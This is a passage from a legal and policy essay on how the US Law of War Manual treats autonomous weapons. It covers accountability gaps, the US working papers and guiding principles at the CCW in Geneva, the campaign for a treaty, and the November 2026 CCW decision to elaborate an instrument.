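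Jensen's conclusion is the opposite of the ICRC's. In *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, he argues that the rules on precautions require an analysis but don't require a human to perform it. He would welcome a machine that could someday do the analysis better than a human, and he proposes a legal standard of the "best application possible" instead of the best "humanly possible." The ICRC relies on the wording of Additional Protocol I, which addresses those who plan or decide upon an attack, and on the kind of judgments the rules require. Jensen also quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who doubts that engineers could train a system to apply these rules, because training requires precise labels and the legal terms may be deliberately vague.

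Jensen is probably right that current law does not require a separate human decision about each target. Such a rule would outlaw defensive guns that automatically shoot down incoming shells, which armed forces have used for years with little legal objection. But his argument that a machine could do the legal analysis fits poorly with section 6.5.9.3. If only people owe the duties, a machine's analysis can help them but cannot fulfill the duties for them, and somebody still has to decide that the analysis is good enough for a particular attack. In its 2017 paper, the Department of Defense similarly describes such functions as aids to human judgment, not replacements for it.

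### The accountability gap

Suppose the munitions attack the civilian radar and kill the six technicians. Human Rights Watch argued in its 2015 report *Mind the Gap* that it might be impossible to punish anyone for such deaths. A machine cannot form criminal intent, and neither the commander nor the programmers meant to kill civilians. The families would also have trouble suing in American courts, because the military and its contractors have broad immunity.

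Commanders are responsible for their own decisions to launch. A commander who deliberately used the munitions to attack civilians could be guilty of a war crime, as with any other weapon. Superiors may also be liable under the doctrine of command responsibility if they knew or should have known that their subordinates were committing crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. For example, a general could be liable for letting an officer keep deliberately launching munitions at civilian radars. Human Rights Watch objects that the doctrine depends on a subordinate's crime, and a munition cannot commit one. That objection is sound, so command responsibility covers crimes that human subordinates commit with autonomous weapons but not software errors.

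State responsibility does not depend on finding a guilty individual. The Department of Defense accepts that a state is responsible for its forces' use of autonomous weapons, and a state that violates the law of war may owe compensation. But the department also says that mere accidents and malfunctions are not violations, even if civilians die. If nobody could have foreseen the munitions' error, there may be neither a crime nor a violation by the state. The same is true when a conventional bomb goes astray because of a faulty fin, so this gap in responsibility predates autonomous weapons. But autonomy could widen the gap if errors that would once have been a person's bad decisions become machine malfunctions.

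Good testing and training can narrow the gap. A commander who has read test results showing that the munitions sometimes attack civilian radars cannot claim to have been unaware of the risk. In a 2020 statement to the Geneva experts' group, the United States added that doctrine and procedures set standards by which a state can hold commanders and operators accountable under its domestic law. An American officer who ignored the limits on a weapon's use might be guilty of dereliction of duty without having committed a war crime. The United States has also suggested that weapons could automatically record what they do. These records would help investigators if the military shared them.

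### Lawyers and civilian-protection staff

Commanders depend on other people to carry out these duties. In February 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force. He told Fox News he wanted lawyers who give sound constitutional advice and do not act as roadblocks. Critics feared that the remaining lawyers would hesitate to tell commanders that an attack was unlawful. The next month, news organizations reported that the department also planned to close offices that work to prevent civilian casualties, including its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. A commander planning the radar attack would need such specialists to estimate how many people are in the village and identify the civilian sites that the munitions must avoid.

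## How campaigners and governments in Geneva received this reading of the law

Direct comment on section 6.5.9 is hard to find. The best-known criticism of the Law of War Manual in 2015 and 2016 concerned other parts, above all the pages on journalists. Scholars may have cited the passage on autonomy more often than the public debate suggests. But campaigners and governments that disagree with the United States about autonomous weapons have mostly criticized Directive 3000.09 and US statements in Geneva. Human Rights Watch's detailed 2023 review of the directive, for example, did not discuss the Manual. One likely reason is that campaigners don't dispute the claim that no rule specifically bans autonomy, and want a treaty because no such rule exists.

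The clearest citation of the section comes from the United States itself. In 2024, when the UN Secretary-General was collecting governments' views on autonomous weapons, it quoted the Manual's sentence that the law of war "does not require weapons to make legal determinations," even if their software can make factual ones. The United States wanted to correct the belief that the weapon itself must comply with distinction and proportionality, which it considered an easy mistake to make.

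### The working papers of 2017 to 2019

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework treaty with five protocols, each on one category of weapon, such as blinding lasers. Its members took up autonomous weapons in 2013 and later gave the subject to a group of governmental experts. The group works by consensus, so a single government can block a text. The Department of Defense General Counsel's office lists the American papers for these talks in *Other Official Documents Related to the Law of War*, among the documents that military lawyers may find useful in addition to the Manual.

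The Department of Defense presented both of the Manual's claims in Geneva in the November 2017 paper "Autonomy in Weapon Systems." There the department states that using autonomy to help operate weapons "is not illegal per se" and repeats the sentence about legal determinations almost word for word, without naming the Manual. The one difference is that the paper has weapons that take "some form of action or decision" without direction from a human, where the Manual has weapons that make "factual determinations."

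The newer wording describes the machine better than the Manual's phrase, which suggests a neat division between software that finds facts and people who apply the law. If a weapon attacks whatever its software classifies as a tank, nobody considers the legal question again after the classification. The person who launched the weapon must have decided in advance that anything the software is likely to classify as a tank may lawfully be attacked.

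The 2017 paper also added material on legal reviews and accountability. People who commit wrongdoing while developing or testing a weapon could be accountable, at least under domestic law. The department concedes that the law of war gives no simple answer about how much care armed forces owe civilians, and would judge this by the general practice of states and the common standards of the military profession. That is a weak guide for new kinds of weapons, because states have yet to develop a practice for them. The paper did not persuade most states. Acheson (2017), in *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?*, reported from the same session that a majority saw a legally binding instrument as the best option.

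In its 2018 paper on humanitarian benefits, the United States built a whole argument on the Manual's brief remark that autonomy can help armed forces obey the law. It lists five ways to reduce harm to civilians:

- munitions that destroy or disable themselves
- software that helps commanders notice civilians
- better estimates of what an attack will do
- automated targeting
- defenses that reduce the need to shoot back at once

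Most of the examples concern precision or information rather than weapons that choose their own targets. In the Vietnam War, American aircraft flew hundreds of sorties over seven years against the Thanh Hoa bridge before a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it, but people had chosen the bridge as the target. The Sensor-Fuzed Weapon is a closer precedent, because its submunitions detect and attack individual armored vehicles. The United States concludes that governments should encourage such innovation and not "stigmatize or ban" it. This policy recommendation does not follow from the Manual's account of existing law, since a lawyer could accept everything in section 6.5.9 and still favor a ban.

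In its 2019 paper on implementing the law, the United States cited the Manual by name for the general rules on attacks in chapter 5, but not for section 6.5.9. It kept the principle that duties fall on combatants, not machines, and added the three uses of autonomy described earlier, with tests for each. A lawful missile becomes inherently indiscriminate if engineers add an autonomous function that selects civilian objects at random. The paper offers an additional way to satisfy distinction when a weapon is activated before anyone has identified the targets. The commander can use the weapon to keep enemy forces out of an area that is itself a military objective. This option needs care because civilians who enter such an area remain civilians.

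The paper also proposed that weapons flag unusual uses for investigators, much as banks flag suspicious transactions.

### The guiding principles of 2019

In 2019 the experts agreed on eleven guiding principles, and the CCW's members endorsed them. The United States, Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea reprinted them in *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The second principle is that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on using weapons "since accountability cannot be transferred to machines," and that this applies throughout the weapon's life cycle.

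For the United States, this principle is close to what section 6.5.9.3 already says. A commander who activates a weapon for an hour is responsible for that decision, whether or not anyone approves each strike. A supporter of a treaty can draw a different conclusion from the same sentence, arguing that if a machine cannot be accountable, some person has to be, and that holding a person responsible is fair only if that person had enough control over what happened. The principle does not state how much control is enough, or when a human must exercise it.

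Other principles are similarly open to interpretation. Interaction between humans and machines "may take various forms" at various stages of a weapon's life, which could mean a person watching the weapon in combat or engineers testing it years earlier. The governments also affirmed the principles "without prejudice to the result of future discussions," so none of them gave up an argument for or against a treaty by agreeing. In their report of the same year, the experts repeated the Martens clause, including its reference to the dictates of public conscience.

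Each side then used the principles for its own purposes. The United States' *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) argued that more work on how existing law applies would help states review new weapons. The campaign group Article 36, named after the treaty rule on weapons reviews, objected in its *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019) that France and Germany had relabeled the text a political declaration without changing its content. They could then claim to have kept an earlier promise to work for such a declaration.

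### The draft articles of 2023

The draft articles are the fullest attempt to write the American reading of the law into an international text. Poland joined the six original sponsors in a later revision, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

The first article prohibits states from designing autonomous weapons to target civilians, to spread terror among them, or to conduct engagements that would invariably cause excessive civilian harm. It also prohibits designing them to conduct engagements for which commanders and operators would not be responsible. The Manual has no equivalent of this last prohibition. But the department considers whoever uses a weapon responsible for using it, so the prohibition would perhaps exclude only a weapon that could start an attack without anyone activating it.

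The remaining articles turn the Manual's general duties into a checklist. Developers should consider limiting the types of targets, the area, and the duration of an operation, and try to reduce automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Commanders should consider how well the autonomous functions perform. The ICRC would require the limits on targets, area, and duration, which the sponsors list as precautions to consider.

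The United States presents the articles as a version of the "two-tier approach" that many governments support, in which states prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the others. The resemblance is partly superficial, because the American prohibitions cover weapons that nobody could use lawfully anyway, while supporters of a treaty also want to prohibit weapons that may be lawful today. Under the seventh article, the draft also creates no legal obligations and does not permit anyone to depart from existing ones.

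### The case for a treaty

Human Rights Watch and Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic want a treaty with three main elements. It would ban weapons that by their nature select and engage targets without meaningful human control, ban autonomous weapons that target people, and require meaningful human control over all other autonomous weapons.

The 2023 review measures Directive 3000.09 against these elements and finds that it prohibits no autonomous weapon absolutely. Senior officials can approve a weapon that targets people, and the department can waive their review in cases of urgent military need. The 2023 review also quotes a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the senior officials' review. The department may have built nothing that required one, or it may have interpreted the requirement narrowly. Part of the complaint is that outsiders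 cannot tell which. The directive also does not bind the CIA, which has used armed drones.

Much of the dispute concerns the word "control." The revised directive dropped several references to it. Human Rights Watch prefers "control" because it covers both the mental judgment and the physical act needed to prevent harm. The United States replies that an operator who reflexively approves every strike a machine recommends has control of the weapon but exercises little judgment. It adds that taking control away from a person can serve that person's intentions, citing an Air Force system that takes over an aircraft about to hit the ground and returns control once the danger has passed.

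These examples do show that control alone is not enough. They are a weaker objection to *meaningful* control, because few campaigners would call reflexive button-pushing meaningful. Human Rights Watch complains that nobody has specified what the American standard's "appropriate" level of judgment is or who decides, and "meaningful" has the same weakness.

Stop Killer Robots, the campaign that Human Rights Watch co-founded in 2012, counts 130 countries in favor of a binding treaty, as Edwards (2026) reports in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*. The campaign's director says about a dozen oppose one, including the United States, Israel and Russia. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, published midway through the November 2026 conference, gives a lower figure, probably because it covers only the states taking part. On either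 count, most governments reject the American conclusion that a new treaty is unnecessary, though they may still accept the Manual's account of the law as it stands.

### Why the United States opposes one

In March 2023 the State Department told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was "not the right time" to begin negotiating a binding instrument, because states still disagreed on basic issues. The 2024 submission added the humanitarian argument that new restrictions could slow the development of "smart" weapons and leave armed forces using "dumb" ones that put civilians at greater risk.

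The United States most recently stated its position in a working paper dated November 4, 2026. Edwards reports that the United States argued nobody has established that autonomous weapons are inherently indiscriminate or excessively injurious, or that they need new prohibitions. It also argued that governments could adopt a nonbinding instrument faster and update it as technology changes, without creating separate legal regimes that apply only to the countries that ratify a treaty.

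The argument about speed is reasonable, since treaties are slow to make and slower to amend. The point about separate regimes would be a reason against almost every arms treaty, including those on mines and cluster munitions. The United States is probably right about inherent indiscriminateness, but states don't need to find a weapon unlawful before they ban it. They can ban one because they expect armed forces to misuse it or because they object to it morally. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, by design or in practice, and systems whose effects humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control.

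### The 2026 sessions and the November decision

The experts finished three years of work in early September 2026 and adopted a set of elements for a possible instrument. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries agreed to the result. The elements describe a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system."

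In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari calls the report a significant diplomatic breakthrough but the description only a mixed success, because it leaves key questions unresolved. Earlier drafts covered only components that were functionally integrated with a weapon. Under the final wording, a sensor or a computer in a military network might count as part of an autonomous weapon because it *could* contribute to an attack, and might then need a separate legal review. Sari does not think this breadth is necessarily a flaw, but doubts that it was clearly intended. Because of the requirement of loss of life, a gun that only shoots down mortar shells might fall outside the description. The American precedents, which include decades of uncontroversial use of such guns, would then be less relevant to the weapons under discussion.

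Human Rights Watch called the report "significantly watered down" but welcomed record support for negotiations (*UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing*, 2026). A year earlier, 42 countries had jointly declared the draft text a sufficient basis for negotiating. By September the number was over 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

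The CCW's review conference in November had to decide what came next, and governments arrived with incompatible plans:

| Proposal | Timetable | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | 25 days of negotiation in 2027 | Draft protocol in 2027 |
| Elmer Schialer of Peru, a committee chair | 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 | Draft protocol by 2028 |
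| United States | Five more years of expert work | Nonbinding instrument |

*Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) describes the seven countries' plan, and *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes Schialer's plan.

According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a report from Geneva that openly favors a treaty, a clear majority backed a deadline of 2028 early in the week. By Thursday evening, delegates were debating a sentence under which the protocol would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add new rules only "where necessary." The United States could have accepted much of that sentence without giving up anything in section 6.5.9.

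At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text still included a plan to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions." Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and neither was in the text by half past three. On November 21 the conference decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument." Løvold reports that the instrument's content was unclear and its legal status unsettled.

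Løvold concludes that Russia and the United States got what they sought. That seems truer of Russia, whose objections dominate his account of the final hours. The United States had asked for an explicitly nonbinding instrument and got one whose legal status is still undecided, but it kept its veto over any binding protocol under the CCW.

Løvold expects governments that want binding rules to seek them outside the CCW, as earlier governments did with the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. The United States had argued against that route in 2024, warning that efforts without consensus, or without all interested states, could lead to fragmentation.
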